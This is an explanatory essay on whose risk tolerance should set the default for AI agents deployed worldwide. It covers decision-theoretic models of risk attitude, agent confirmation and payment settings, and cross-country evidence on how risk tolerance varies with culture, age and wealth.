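# Whose risk tolerance should be the default for globally deployed AI agents

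## What a risk attitude is and where an AI agent has one

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person with little supervision. It may book a flight, buy concert tickets, rewrite part of a program or clear out a folder of old files. The results of such tasks are rarely certain. The fare may fall tomorrow, and the old files may turn out to matter. So the agent has to weigh likely gains against possible losses, and its risk attitude is how it weighs them. People weigh them differently, and a developer may offer the same agent in almost every country. The developer therefore needs a default, the setting an agent follows when its user has chosen nothing, and a permitted range, the settings users may choose from. Deciding whose attitude should set the default draws on decision theory, experiments in economics and psychology,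 and the ethics of acting for somebody else.

A risk attitude is how strongly someone prefers a safer option to a riskier one when the values and probabilities stay fixed. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as highly as dinner at a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and both put their chance of getting a table at about 50%, while the mediocre one is certain to have room. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, and Kate reserves a table at the mediocre one. Knowing all their tastes and beliefs would not be enough to predict these choices, so an AI assistant planning dinner for either of them would also need to know that person's risk attitude.

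### The price of a gamble

Choices about money can measure a person's attitude to risk. Someone might be offered a choice between a sure sum and an even chance of 1,000 or nothing, in any currency. If the sure sum is 10, nearly everyone will prefer the gamble, and if it is 990, nearly everyone will take the sure sum. Somewhere in between is the sum that a given person finds exactly as good as the gamble, called her certainty equivalent. Experimenters find it by offering a range of sure sums and noting where she switches. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same kind of choices in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*.

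The average payoff of the gamble is 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500. A risk-neutral person has a certainty equivalent of 500 because she considers only the average. A person who would swap the gamble for 250 is risk-averse, because she gives up 250 of average payoff to avoid the uncertainty. A person who would accept no less than 600 is risk-seeking. "Risk tolerance" refers to the same scale, with higher tolerance meaning more willingness to take risks.

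Two bets with the same average payoff can differ greatly in risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare an even chance of winning 10 or losing 1 with an even chance of winning 1,000,010 or losing 1,000,001. Both bets have an average payoff of 4.5, but few people would treat them as the same.

### Two explanations of one price

Suppose, then, that a user's certainty equivalent for the 1,000-or-nothing gamble is 250. The standard explanation comes from expected utility theory. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to a person, and the expected utility of a gamble is the average of those numbers, each weighted by its probability:

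EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

On this theory, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility. She need not be neutral about money, since a second 500 may do her less good than the first. Suppose she has no other money and her utility is the square root of the sum she ends up with. Then 1,000 has a utility of about 31.6 and nothing has a utility of 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of about 15.8. A sure 250 has the same utility, because the square root of 250 is also about 15.8. The first 250 does her as much good as the next 750, so a half chance of getting both is worth the same to her as getting the first 250 for certain.

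Someone could also arrive at 250 for a different reason. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak describes two people who both prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob gets as much pleasure from the second $50 as from the first, but he would rather be sure of getting something than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory can represent caution only through the curve of the utility function, so a theorist who sees only this choice must describe Bob as if each extra dollar mattered less to him, which Buchak thinks is wrong.

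Her alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with two outcomes, start from the worse one and add the possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting it:

REU = u(worse) + r(p)·(u(better) − u(worse))

The risk function r satisfies r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it never falls as the probability rises. When r(p) = p, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p² and utility equals money, an even chance of improvement gets a weight of 0.25, and the gamble is worth 0 + 0.25 × 1,000 = 250.

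With more than two outcomes the procedure is the same, one step at a time from the bottom. If the outcomes run from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or better, then

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)·(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(Pₙ)·(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁))

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, illustrates this with a man choosing between a stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected utility maximizer just barely prefers it. If his utilities and probabilities stay the same but r(p) = p², the start-up's value drops to 3.10 and he keeps the stable job. If r(p) is instead the square root of p, which gives extra weight to the better outcomes, its value rises to 4.88.

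So the square-root user and the p-squared user both sell the gamble for 250, one because extra money does her less and less good and the other because she gives more weight to the worse outcome. An agent would serve both of them well by treating the gamble as worth 250, and the difference between them doesn't matter for any gamble that offers a chance p of a prize X and otherwise nothing. Square-root utility and the p-squared risk function both give such a gamble a certainty equivalent of p²X. An agent therefore couldn't tell the two kinds of user apart by watching them choose among these gambles, however many choices it saw.

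The two come apart once there is money underneath. Give each user 10,000 that she keeps whatever the coin does:

| Gamble | Risk-neutral | Square-root utility | r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of 1,000 or nothing | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 90% chance of 1,000, otherwise nothing | 900 | 810 | 810 |
| Even chance of 11,000 or 10,000 | 10,500 | 10,494 | 10,250 |

The square-root user will now give up only about 6 to avoid the gamble, because having 1,000 more or less hardly changes how much she values each additional unit of money. The p-squared user will still give up 250. If an agent learned the figure of 250 from each of them when they were poor and kept acting on it after both had a windfall, it would be right about the p-squared user but badly wrong about the square-root user.

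Two older results, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, suggest that the curve of utility cannot fully explain most people's attitudes to risk. One is Matthew Rabin's proof that if an expected utility maximizer turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Many people might refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining $1 billion.

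The other result is Maurice Allais's paradox. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities to the three sums fits both preferences, because the first requires 0.1·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0) to be greater than 0.11·u($1m) and the second requires the reverse. Risk-weighted utility can fit both, for example by combining square-root utility with r(p) = p². A person with this combination is cautious in both ways at once and would sell the 1,000-or-nothing gamble for 62.50.

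Some defenders of expected utility remove the contradiction by redescribing the outcomes, so that "nothing, and regret at having passed up a sure million" counts as worse than plain nothing. Others accept that people choose this way but call it irrational, because people who weight probabilities can make plans they later refuse to carry out, or turn down free information. An agent's developer doesn't have to settle this dispute to see why it matters in practice. "Risk-averse" here describes anyone who values a gamble below its average payoff, whether or not they weight probabilities, and a single certainty equivalent isn't enough to tell whether they do.

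### Where the attitude shows in an agent's work

An agent can face the same gamble as a coin toss for 1,000 in ordinary errands. Suppose it can book a family's flights today and save 300 on the usual price. If it waits, there is an even chance that a sale will save 1,000 or that the price will return to normal. An agent that values this gamble at 250 books now, while a risk-neutral agent values it at 500 and waits, though both may have judged the odds correctly.

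An agent often has to choose between acting and asking first. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires an agent and its user to agree on a scope that covers what the agent may do, how much it may spend, and when it must stop and check. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London booked through a saved travel account. In the recommended response, the agent lists its assumptions, proposes a budget of $4,000, and asks for approval before it reserves anything. Checking takes a minute of the user's time and reduces the chance of an expensive mistake. How large that reduction must be to justify the minute depends partly on the user's risk attitude.

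The stakes are higher when an action can't be undone. OpenAI wants the assistant to prefer reversible actions, to back up data before irreversible ones, and to err on the side of caution when a user's goals are unclear. This guidance is already a kind of risk attitude, though not a quantified one. Backups and trial runs take time, and an agent that always chose the reversible option would sometimes choose the slower or more expensive one.

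Payment systems for agents have begun to turn such choices into settings. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an open standard for purchases by software agents, the user either approves each final purchase or signs a set of constraints and lets the agent buy alone. An earlier version of AP2 had one field for whether the user must confirm the shopping cart and another for whether the item must be refundable. A refundable ticket usually costs more, but the user gets the fare back if the trip is cancelled. An agent that picks one is buying insurance with the user's money, and some users would prefer the cheaper ticket.

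### What sets the attitude

Three layers produce the behavior a user sees. The deepest is the model's trained disposition, its tendency to choose safer or riskier options when nobody has told it how much risk to take. Developers may shape this disposition on purpose, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can also teach behavior the company did not intend. Mikaelson and colleagues find that most of the newest models are close to risk-neutral, with exceptions.

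The product built around the model adds spending caps, confirmation screens, saved preferences and buttons for applying changes automatically. These can constrain the agent more tightly than training does. Under AP2, deterministic code has to check a purchase against the constraints the user signed, so a risk-tolerant model with a cap of $1,000 cannot spend $1,200.

The user's instructions come last, and they usually settle less than they seem to. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The price cap rules out a large loss, but the instructions don't specify whether the agent should take passable seats at $600 now or wait for better ones that may sell out first. If no product setting covers this, the agent chooses according to its trained disposition,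 and the user may never notice that there was a choice.

OpenAI's distinction between hard rules and defaults fits the developer's problem fairly well. Hard rules are those no user can override, while defaults are the model's "best guess" where nobody has specified a preference. Applied to risk, the hard rules would set the limits of the permitted range, and the default would be the agent's starting point within it.

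### Caution and miscalculation

A third way to arrive at 250 is to misjudge the odds. A risk-neutral agent that wrongly believes the chance of winning is one in four would value the gamble at 0.25 × 1,000 = 250. From the outside, it looks exactly like a cautious agent that has the odds right.

A wrong probability estimate and a cautious risk attitude need different fixes. Suppose the agent undervalues an even chance of 1,000 because it estimates the probability of winning at 0.25. The developer mistakes this for risk aversion and compensates with a risk-seeking function, the square root of p. The weight on winning becomes the square root of 0.25, or 0.5, and the agent now values the gamble at 500, as the developer wanted. Later, an update corrects the agent's estimate to 0.5. The weight rises to about 0.71, and the agent starts turning down sure offers of 700 in favor of the gamble.

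Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, designed an experiment to separate misreading a risk from being willing to take it. They gave six language models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone in uncertain wind, assigning urgency to patients, and allocating investments. Participants first reported how dangerous the situation was and then chose what to do, which let the researchers compare actions at the same reported level of danger. Most of the models were fairly consistent in their willingness to take risks. The method relies on participants acting on the danger they report, which is hard to be sure of.

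### The choice a developer cannot avoid

If the default certainty equivalent for the gamble is 400, an agent will accept a sure offer only when it exceeds 400. A user whose own certainty equivalent is 250 would take a sure 300, but her agent gambles, and half the time she gets nothing. Another user, whose certainty equivalent is 500, would rather gamble than take a sure 450, but his agent takes the money. Lowering the default to 250 helps her, but his agent will then accept any offer above 250, including many that he would have refused. The mismatch is the distance between the risk attitude an agent acts on and that of the person it acts for. Wherever users differ, no single default can eliminate it for all of them.

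Letting users change the setting helps those who do so, but a developer may want to limit the range so that an agent won't stake a user's rent on a one-in-a-hundred chance because the user once chose the highest setting. Much depends on what the agent is for. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish a representative, which stands in for its user and so should copy her attitude, from a tool, whose attitude a developer might set or restrict to get good results. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) examines Buchak's rule that people choosing for someone whose attitude they don't know should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude.

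*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, a Global Priorities Institute seminar by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, starts from the observation that people tend to treat small and large gambles inconsistently. Orthodox expected utility theory rules out this inconsistency but doesn't specify which of the attitudes should change, so a designer who follows the theory must still decide how cautious the agent will be.

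The agent also can't ask the user every time. OpenAI warns that too many requests for confirmation train people to approve everything without reading, so the requests no longer protect anyone. If a developer doesn't set a risk attitude, the agent will still choose one way or the other when offered a sure 300 or an even chance of 1,000. Its default will then be whatever training happened to produce, and the permitted range will be however far users can persuade the agent to depart from that default.

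## How risk attitudes differ between and within countries

How badly a default fits depends on how much users differ, and on whether they differ mainly between countries or within them. The broadest evidence on both comes from the Global Preference Survey. In 2012, the polling company Gallup asked 80,000 people in 76 countries the same short set of questions. These countries have about 90% of the world's population, and most were represented by a representative sample of about 1,000 people. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) used the answers to compare attitudes to risk, along with patience, trust and other traits.

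### Five choices and a self-rating

The first half of the risk measure is a "staircase", a series of choices in which each answer determines the next question. In the euro version, the interviewer first offered a choice between a sure €160 and an even chance of €300 or nothing. The sure amount then rose to €240 for people who took the gamble and fell to €80 for people who took the money. After five choices, the interviewer knew the person's certainty equivalent to within about €10. Someone who values even gambles at a quarter of the prize, like the users who would sell a 1,000-or-nothing gamble for 250, would take the sure €160 and €80 but gamble when offered €40, €60 and €70, which puts their certainty equivalent between €70 and €80.

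Nobody received money for these answers. Falk and colleagues set the hypothetical sums at the same share of median income in every country, then rounded them to keep the arithmetic easy.

The other half is a single question on which people rate, from 0 to 10, how willing they are in general to take risks. To decide how much each half should count, the researchers had 409 German undergraduates make choices for real money and answer a long list of candidate survey questions. They kept the questions that best predicted the paid choices and weighted each by how well it predicted them. The staircase got a weight of 0.473 and the self-rating 0.527.

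A pretest in 22 countries led to small changes in wording. For example, "lottery" troubled some Muslim participants, so the researchers replaced it with "draw". Some mistakes remained in the fieldwork. In Iran, interviewers offered all 2,507 respondents ten times the intended stakes. In one Ugandan language, they multiplied only the gamble's prize by ten, which made the gamble far more attractive than intended. The researchers could not correct either error, though the Ugandan one affected only 132 people.

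Falk and colleagues report each score as a distance from the world average in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.

| Region | Countries | Average willingness to take risks |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11 | +0.34 |
| North Africa and Middle East | 9 | +0.16 |
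| United States, Canada and Australia | 3 | +0.15 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 13 | −0.03 |
| South and East Asia | 13 | −0.10 |
| Western Europe | 11 | −0.11 |
| Eastern Europe | 16 | −0.12 |

The ten most risk-tolerant countries are all in Africa or the Middle East. China, Japan and South Korea all come out as risk-averse.

The 76 countries make 2,850 possible pairs, and in 78% of these the two countries' averages differ by more than chance would easily explain (at the 1% significance level). This is good evidence that most of the differences are real but very little evidence that they are large, because with samples of 1,000, a gap of roughly 0.11 standard deviations is enough to pass the test.

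### What the 9% means

A better measure of the size of country differences is the share of the total variation between individuals that lies between countries. Falk and colleagues put it at 9.0% for risk. Variation here means variance, the average squared distance of people's scores from the world average. The 9.0% comes from differences between country averages, and the other 91% comes from differences between people and the average of their own country.

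Knowing a stranger's country reduces the typical error in guessing their risk tolerance score by about 5%. The typical error is one standard deviation when guessing the world average, and the square root of 0.91, or about 0.95 standard deviations, when guessing the country's average. Even the two regions furthest apart in the table overlap a great deal. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from sub-Saharan Africa is more risk-tolerant than a randomly chosen Western European about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the two populations were identical.

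Differences between countries probably account for more than 9% of the variance in risk tolerance. People answer survey questions inconsistently, and this noise exaggerates the differences within a country but mostly cancels out in country averages. Dividing the 9% by the fraction of the variance that isn't noise corrects for this. Earlier studies that asked people the same kind of risk question twice found a correlation of around 0.6 between the answers, which would raise the share to 15%. Falk and colleagues also try a very pessimistic correlation of 0.33, which gives about 27%. Noise would have to make up more than four-fifths of the variance before differences between countries outweighed those within them.

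The 9% figure also describes only the sample, in which Suriname has 504 respondents and China 2,574, and a particular product's users could be a very different mix. It is also an average over all countries. The most and least risk-tolerant countries are at least a full standard deviation apart, so nationality is far more informative about people in those countries than the 9% suggests. But for most users, a separate default for each country would still miss most of the differences between them.

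### Age, sex and skill with numbers

Within countries, women are on average more risk-averse than men, by a little under a fifth of a standard deviation. The average difference has the same direction in 95% of the countries, but it is a weak guide to individuals, since a randomly chosen man is more risk-tolerant than a randomly chosen woman only about 55% of the time.

Age matters more. On the curve that Falk and colleagues fitted, a 60-year-old scores about 0.42 standard deviations lower on risk tolerance than a 20-year-old of the same sex, country and self-rated math skill. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. Age may explain some of that regional gap, since African populations are much younger.

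In almost every country, people who rate themselves better at mathematics are also more willing to take risks. The researchers use this self-rating as a rough stand-in for cognitive ability. But in experiments with students, *All over the map* (l'Haridon and Vieider, 2019) found that those with higher grades were no more risk-tolerant overall, though they made fewer erratic choices and responded more closely to changes in probability. Some of what looks like caution in people with weaker numerical skills may therefore be difficulty with the questions.

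Country, sex, age and mathematical skill together account for about 17% of the variation in risk attitudes in the Global Preference Survey. The rest is noise or differences between people who match on all four.

### Paid choices in 30 countries

L'Haridon and Vieider collected their data in 2011 and 2012, the same period as the survey, but from fewer people and in much more detail. In sessions of about an hour, 2,939 students in 30 countries each priced 28 gambles, some over gains, some over losses and one that mixed the two. At the end, the experimenters picked one choice at random and paid it out. A student who always chose the option with the higher average payoff could expect about €18 in local purchasing power.

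With that many choices per person, the researchers could fit prospect theory, a description of how people actually choose under risk. In this theory people judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand now, they feel losses more strongly than gains, and they distort probabilities. l'Haridon and Vieider describe the distortion with two numbers:

w(p) = exp(−β·(−ln p)^α)

Here w(p) is the weight a person gives to a chance p of winning, and it does the same job as the function r in Buchak's theory. The number α is sensitivity. At 1, and with β also at 1, people treat probabilities at face value, and as α falls they see less and less difference between, say, a 30% chance and a 60% chance. The number β is pessimism, and a higher value means less weight on winning. Across all the students, α was 0.602 and β was 0.908 for gains. Because the sums were small, l'Haridon and Vieider treat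 the value of money as proportional to the amount. On that assumption, and with the prize scaled up to 1,000 for illustration, the average student would value three gambles like this:

| Chance of winning 1,000 | Average payoff | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 125 | 244 |
| 1 in 2 | 500 | 483 |
| 7 in 8 | 875 | 763 |

The same person is risk-seeking about long shots, close to neutral at even odds, and risk-averse when a win is likely. Students in all 30 countries showed this pattern to some degree. The pattern reverses for losses, where people are cautious about unlikely losses and gamble to escape likely ones. A survey that asks only about even chances, as the Global Preference Survey does, misses how risk attitudes change with the odds.

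Pessimism was the parameter that differed most clearly outside the West. Germany, Australia and the United States had the highest values for gains. Middle-income countries such as Brazil, Malaysia and Vietnam mostly fell between 0.8 and 0.9, and Ethiopia, Peru, Nicaragua and Nigeria had the lowest values. With sensitivity held at the global figure, someone with a pessimism of 1.05, about the US estimate, would value an even chance of 1,000 at 431, which is risk-averse. Someone with a pessimism of 0.75, which would belong in the lowest group, would value the same chance at 548, which is risk-seeking.

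Loss aversion complicates the ranking. The average student counted a loss 1.94 times as heavily as an equal gain, and so would accept a coin flip to win 100 only if the possible loss was no more than about 52. Students in poorer countries were more averse to losses in this sense, even though they took more risk when a gamble involved only gains or only losses. People in a country described as "risk-tolerant" may therefore gamble readily over the size of a bonus but avoid bets that could leave them worse off than they started.

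l'Haridon and Vieider also estimated how much of the variation lies between countries. For pessimism about gains it was 13.3%, and for the matching measure on losses 6.4%, so a completely different method gives results close to the survey's 9%. For sensitivity to probability and for aversion to losses the share was around 30%. Nationality says more about how people handle probabilities and losses than about how bold they are in general.

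All the participants were students, mostly at public universities in large cities, which is an obvious weakness. A student in Addis Ababa may be less typical of Ethiopians than a student in Berlin is of Germans. The samples were also uneven. Australia supplied 61 people, and the Saudi sample was all male because the local contact was not allowed to interact with female students. The researchers' best answer to the concern about using students is a separate experiment with a representative sample of rural Ethiopians, who had attitudes similar to the Ethiopian students' and were more risk-tolerant than the Western students. Student selection therefore probably doesn't explain the Ethiopian result. The experiment covered only one of the 30 countries, although Ethiopia is the poorest of them and one of the most extreme.

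Both projects found that Western Europe is fairly cautious and that the African countries they cover are mostly not. Their results differ for the United States and Australia, which belong to a group with above-average risk tolerance in the survey but were among the three most pessimistic countries in the paid experiments. An American technology company that wants to know whether its own country is bold or cautious by world standards would therefore get different answers from the survey and the experiments.

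### Whether the questions mean the same thing everywhere

The self-rating, which makes up half of the survey's measure, may be one reason for the disagreement. Falk and colleagues chose and weighted their questions using only German students. *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe* (Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) repeated that exercise with 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States.

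The staircase predicted risk-taking with real money consistently across the six countries. In Germany, students who scored one standard deviation higher on it took 0.22 standard deviations more risk when real money was at stake, and in the other five countries the figure ranged from 0.19 to 0.32. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the staircase is nearly the same task as the paid one, without the money. The self-rating was a weaker predictor overall. Its figure was 0.24 in Germany and 0.21 in Colombia, but between 0.06 and 0.12 in the other four countries, and in China it was too small to distinguish from zero.

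The original weights are proportional to the German figures. Applying the same rule to the five new countries combined would give the staircase choices a weight of about 0.68 and the self-rating 0.32. A survey designed in those countries would therefore have relied much more on the choices and might have ranked countries somewhat differently.

Bittner, Haering and colleagues (2024), in *Revalidating a survey instrument for measuring risk preferences*, got less consistent results from 414 students in China, the United States and Germany. The self-rating predicted who was risk-averse in China and Germany but not in the United States, while the staircase did so in China and the United States but not in Germany. The two together had some predictive power in all three countries. They also point out that among the students in the 30-country experiments, the self-rating tracked paid choices about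 gains in only 19 countries. The two studies contradict each other on whether the self-rating works in China, and their samples are too small to settle the question.

Dismissing the self-rating would be premature. Kosfeld and colleagues found that it predicted whether students said they smoked or invested in securities, while the paid choices did not. Their statistical analysis suggests that the two methods measure different things, and they take no position on which better measures risk attitude.

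None of these tests can detect whether people in different countries use the rating scale differently. Kosfeld and colleagues rescaled every answer within its own country before comparing it with behavior, so their results show whether people who call themselves a 7 take more risk than compatriots who call themselves a 4, but not whether a Kenyan 7 means the same as a Colombian 7. If people in one country describe themselves more boldly, their self-ratings would still predict behavior within that country but would also push up its national average. Falk and colleagues compared self-rated mathematical skill only within countries for this reason. The same concern seems to apply to self-rated willingness to take risks, which they did compare across countries. The large spread among compatriots is therefore better supported than the ranking of nations, because the within-country results don't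 depend on the scale meaning the same thing everywhere.

### Culture as an explanation

The best-known cultural account of risk attitudes began with a 1998 study by Weber and Hsee, *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception*, which asked people in China, the United States, Germany and Poland how much they would pay for various risky financial options. The Chinese respondents were significantly less risk-averse in their pricing than the Americans, but most of this difference came from how risky they perceived the options to be. After accounting for perceived risk, attitudes in the four countries look much more alike.

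Hsee and Weber's explanation is the "cushion hypothesis". In a collectivist society, family and friends are expected to help a person who loses money, so the loss does less harm. Chicago Booth's *The Stalemate at the Core of Many Unresolved Disputes* also describes a rival "opportunity hypothesis", which starts from the two countries' economic situations. The cushion hypothesis fits the finding that Chinese and American respondents differed in their attitudes to risk in investment decisions but not in medical or academic ones, since relatives can replace lost savings more easily than lost health.

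The cushion hypothesis has held up less well across a wider range of countries. Chew, Ebstein and Lu (2022) still described Americans' greater risk aversion relative to Chinese people as a robust finding, and the 30-country experiments agree, though the gap there is slight. In the Global Preference Survey the order is reversed, with China on the cautious side and the United States in a group with above-average risk taking. The hypothesis predicts a clearly negative correlation between individualism and risk taking, but across 62 countries in the survey, the correlation with a standard index of individualism is −0.01. A measure of the strength of family ties has a correlation of 0.34 with risk taking across 49 countries, so perhaps the family provides the cushion, rather than collectivism in general. But countries with strong family ties differ from others in many ways, and l'Haridon and Vieider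 note that differences in national income could explain Weber and Hsee's four-country pattern just as well.

The other common candidate for a measure of national risk attitudes is "uncertainty avoidance", one of several national scores that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede built mainly from surveys of IBM employees. It is less closely related to risk attitudes than its name suggests, since none of its four questions involves a gamble. They ask how often people feel nervous, how healthy they are, whether a manager needs precise answers to subordinates' questions, and whether breaking company rules is ever acceptable.

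Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index has a respectable correlation of −0.38 with the Global Preference Survey across 62 countries, but that is far too loose for one measure to stand in for the other. African and South American countries are more willing to take risks in the survey than Hofstede's scores suggest, and large parts of Europe and Asia are less so. Kosfeld and colleagues found that neither paid choices nor self-ratings closely matched uncertainty avoidance, though they could compare only six countries.

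The scale may be better at describing how people *perceive* risk. *Cross-cultural differences in risk perception* (1997), which predates Weber and Hsee's similarly titled paper, found that people in Hong Kong and Taiwan paid more attention to the size of possible losses than people in two Western countries, and were less reassured by a high chance of winning. The paper links this to uncertainty avoidance. The finding fits poorly with the cushion hypothesis, under which losses should matter less to people in societies with Chinese roots.

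L'Haridon and Vieider tested whether Hofstede's cultural scales explain differences in risk attitude between countries. It was a fair test because they chose their 30 countries partly to vary on those scales, so that similar neighbors in Europe or Latin America would still differ on uncertainty avoidance. The scales explained almost none of the differences in risk attitude, while a few economic indicators, chiefly national income, explained a large part.

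## How wealth and circumstance change risk taking

National income explains more of the difference in risk tolerance between countries than culture does. People in poorer countries are more willing to take risks, even though richer people within a country tend to be more willing than their poorer compatriots. Bouchouicha and Vieider (2019), in *Growth, Entrepreneurship, and Risk-Tolerance*, call this the risk-income paradox. They found both patterns in World Values Survey answers from 107,000 people in 78 countries, collected between 2005 and 2014.

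### Richer people and poorer countries

Interviewers described someone who values adventure and risk for the sake of an exciting life, and people rated on a six-point scale how much they resembled that person. To test whether the answers reflect financial risk taking, Bouchouicha and Vieider put the same question to 455 people in a district of Karnataka, in India, and also gave them paid choices between sure sums and an even chance of winning 450 rupees. With each step up the scale, the sure sum people valued as much as the gamble was about 8 rupees higher. This link is real but weak, with a difference of only about 42 rupees between the bottom and top of the scale. National averages tracked risk taking more closely. Across 23 countries, they correlated at 0.60 with how willing university students said they were to take financial risks, and at about 0.40 with the students' paid choices over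 gains.

Within countries, an income one standard deviation higher is associated with risk tolerance about 0.07 standard deviations higher. Between countries, a tenfold higher GDP per person is associated with average risk tolerance about 0.26 standard deviations lower. Both effects are small compared with the differences between individuals. On these estimates, someone whose income is one standard deviation below average in a poor country is about 0.12 standard deviations more risk-tolerant than someone whose income is one standard deviation above average in a country with ten times the GDP per person. Poor countries have younger populations, but adjusting for age, sex, education, institutions and geography shrinks the country effect by only a little over a quarter.

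A developer who gave poorer users a more cautious default would therefore match a slight tendency within each country but get the pattern across countries wrong. Even the within-country link is uncertain. People placed their own households on a ten-step income scale, which is a rough measure, and Bouchouicha and Vieider list several other studies that found no link between income and risk tolerance. It is also unclear whether money makes people bolder or bold people earn more because they choose riskier work.

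The student experiments in 30 countries, which used real money, also found more risk taking in poorer countries, so the paradox probably isn't only due to people in different places using a rating scale differently. The Global Preference Survey fits this pattern less well, because it found Eastern Europeans no more willing to take risks than people in the richer West.

Two theories of economic growth predict the paradox. In Oded Galor and Stelios Michalopoulos's theory, risk-tolerant people in very poor societies had more children and passed the trait on, but were the quickest to have smaller families once incomes rose. In Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti's theory, parents raise their children to take risks when entrepreneurs earn more than employees, or when life will be risky anyway. Bouchouicha and Vieider found little sign that risk tolerance is higher where entrepreneurs earn more.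 They found that risk tolerance was higher in countries that had grown quickly, but the link disappeared when they took institutions into account.

The family-size theory fit the data better. In most rich countries, risk-tolerant people have fewer children than their compatriots, and the gap is much smaller in poor countries. But the theory requires risk-tolerant people in the poorest societies to have *more* children, and the estimates imply this for only the six poorest countries in the data. Defenders can reply that almost every country has already moved to smaller families, so the original advantage can no longer be observed.

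Hardship also seems to change how risk taking varies with age. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Risk Taking Across the Life Span* describes a 2016 study in which Rui Mata, Anika Josef and Ralph Hertwig compared 147,118 answers from 77 countries. In Germany, Russia and the United States, older people were less willing to take risks than younger ones, and women less willing than men. In Nigeria, Mali and Pakistan, willingness was higher overall and differed less by age and sex. Willingness stayed high in old age where poverty, homicide and inequality were high. The researchers suggest that people who must compete harder for scarce resources have to keep taking risks.

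The study used the same survey question as Bouchouicha and Vieider, so its result isn't independent evidence for the paradox. It also compared people of different ages at one time, so it can't separate the effect of growing older from that of belonging to an older generation. Still, an agent that became more cautious as its users aged would suit Germans better than Nigerians.

### One attitude at two levels of wealth

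A poorer person who chooses more cautiously need not have a more cautious attitude. Suppose two users both have logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of wealth does them the same amount of good. One owns 500 and the other 50,000. For someone with wealth w, the certainty equivalent c of an even chance of 1,000 or nothing satisfies

ln(w + c) = ½·ln(w + 1,000) + ½·ln(w)

which gives c = √(w·(w + 1,000)) − w. For the poorer user this is √750,000 − 500, or about 366. For the richer user it is about 498, almost the average payoff. Offered a sure 400, the poorer user takes it and the richer one gambles, yet each would do what the other does if they swapped bank accounts.

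| | Owns 500 | Owns 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an even chance of 1,000 or nothing | 366 | 498 |
| Value of an even chance of 10 or nothing | 4.98 | 5.00 |
| Prize needed to risk losing 200 on a coin flip | 333 | 201 |

If the agent's default treats the 1,000 gamble as worth 400 for everybody, it will sometimes turn down a sure 399 that the poorer user would have taken, which costs her about 33. It will also accept a sure 401 that the richer user would have refused, which costs him about 97. He loses more money, but her loss is about 34 times as large as a share of wealth.

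A fixed spending limit exposes poorer users to more risk relative to their wealth. If an agent can risk up to 200 without asking, it can risk 40% of the wealth of a user who has 500, but only 0.4% of the wealth of a user who has 50,000.

Expressing the default as a percentage of the prize doesn't solve this. If the agent learned that the poorer user values the 1,000 gamble at 37% of the prize and applied that figure to every gamble, it would accept a sure 4 over an even chance of 10, even though she values that chance at 4.98. Over a hundred such choices she would collect 400. Taking the gambles would have earned her 500 on average, and less than 400 only about 2% of the time. So the agent needs to know how large a gamble is compared with what the user has.

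The argument so far depends on caution coming from the curvature of people's utility functions. Caution that comes from how people weight probabilities doesn't decrease as they get richer, so we need experiments to find out how much wealth matters in practice.

### Lotteries in Indian villages

Poor farmers often invest less in new seeds and fertilizer than rich ones. *Attitudes toward Risk* (Binswanger, 1980) reports the classic experiment on whether this is because they have different attitudes to risk or just less access to credit and supplies. The answer matters for policy because a government can change access to credit more easily than it can change attitudes.

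The experiment covered 240 households in six villages in some of the poorer regions of India. Each participant chose from a list of coin tosses. In the main version, the safest choice paid 50 rupees either way. A moderately risky one paid 30 or 150, and the riskiest paid nothing or 200, which was more than an unskilled laborer earned in a month. Participants could not lose their own money. They got the list days in advance so they could discuss it with family and friends, as they would a farming decision. Over several weeks, Binswanger raised the stakes from a hundredth of these sums to the full amounts, then asked participants to make hypothetical choices with sums ten times larger.

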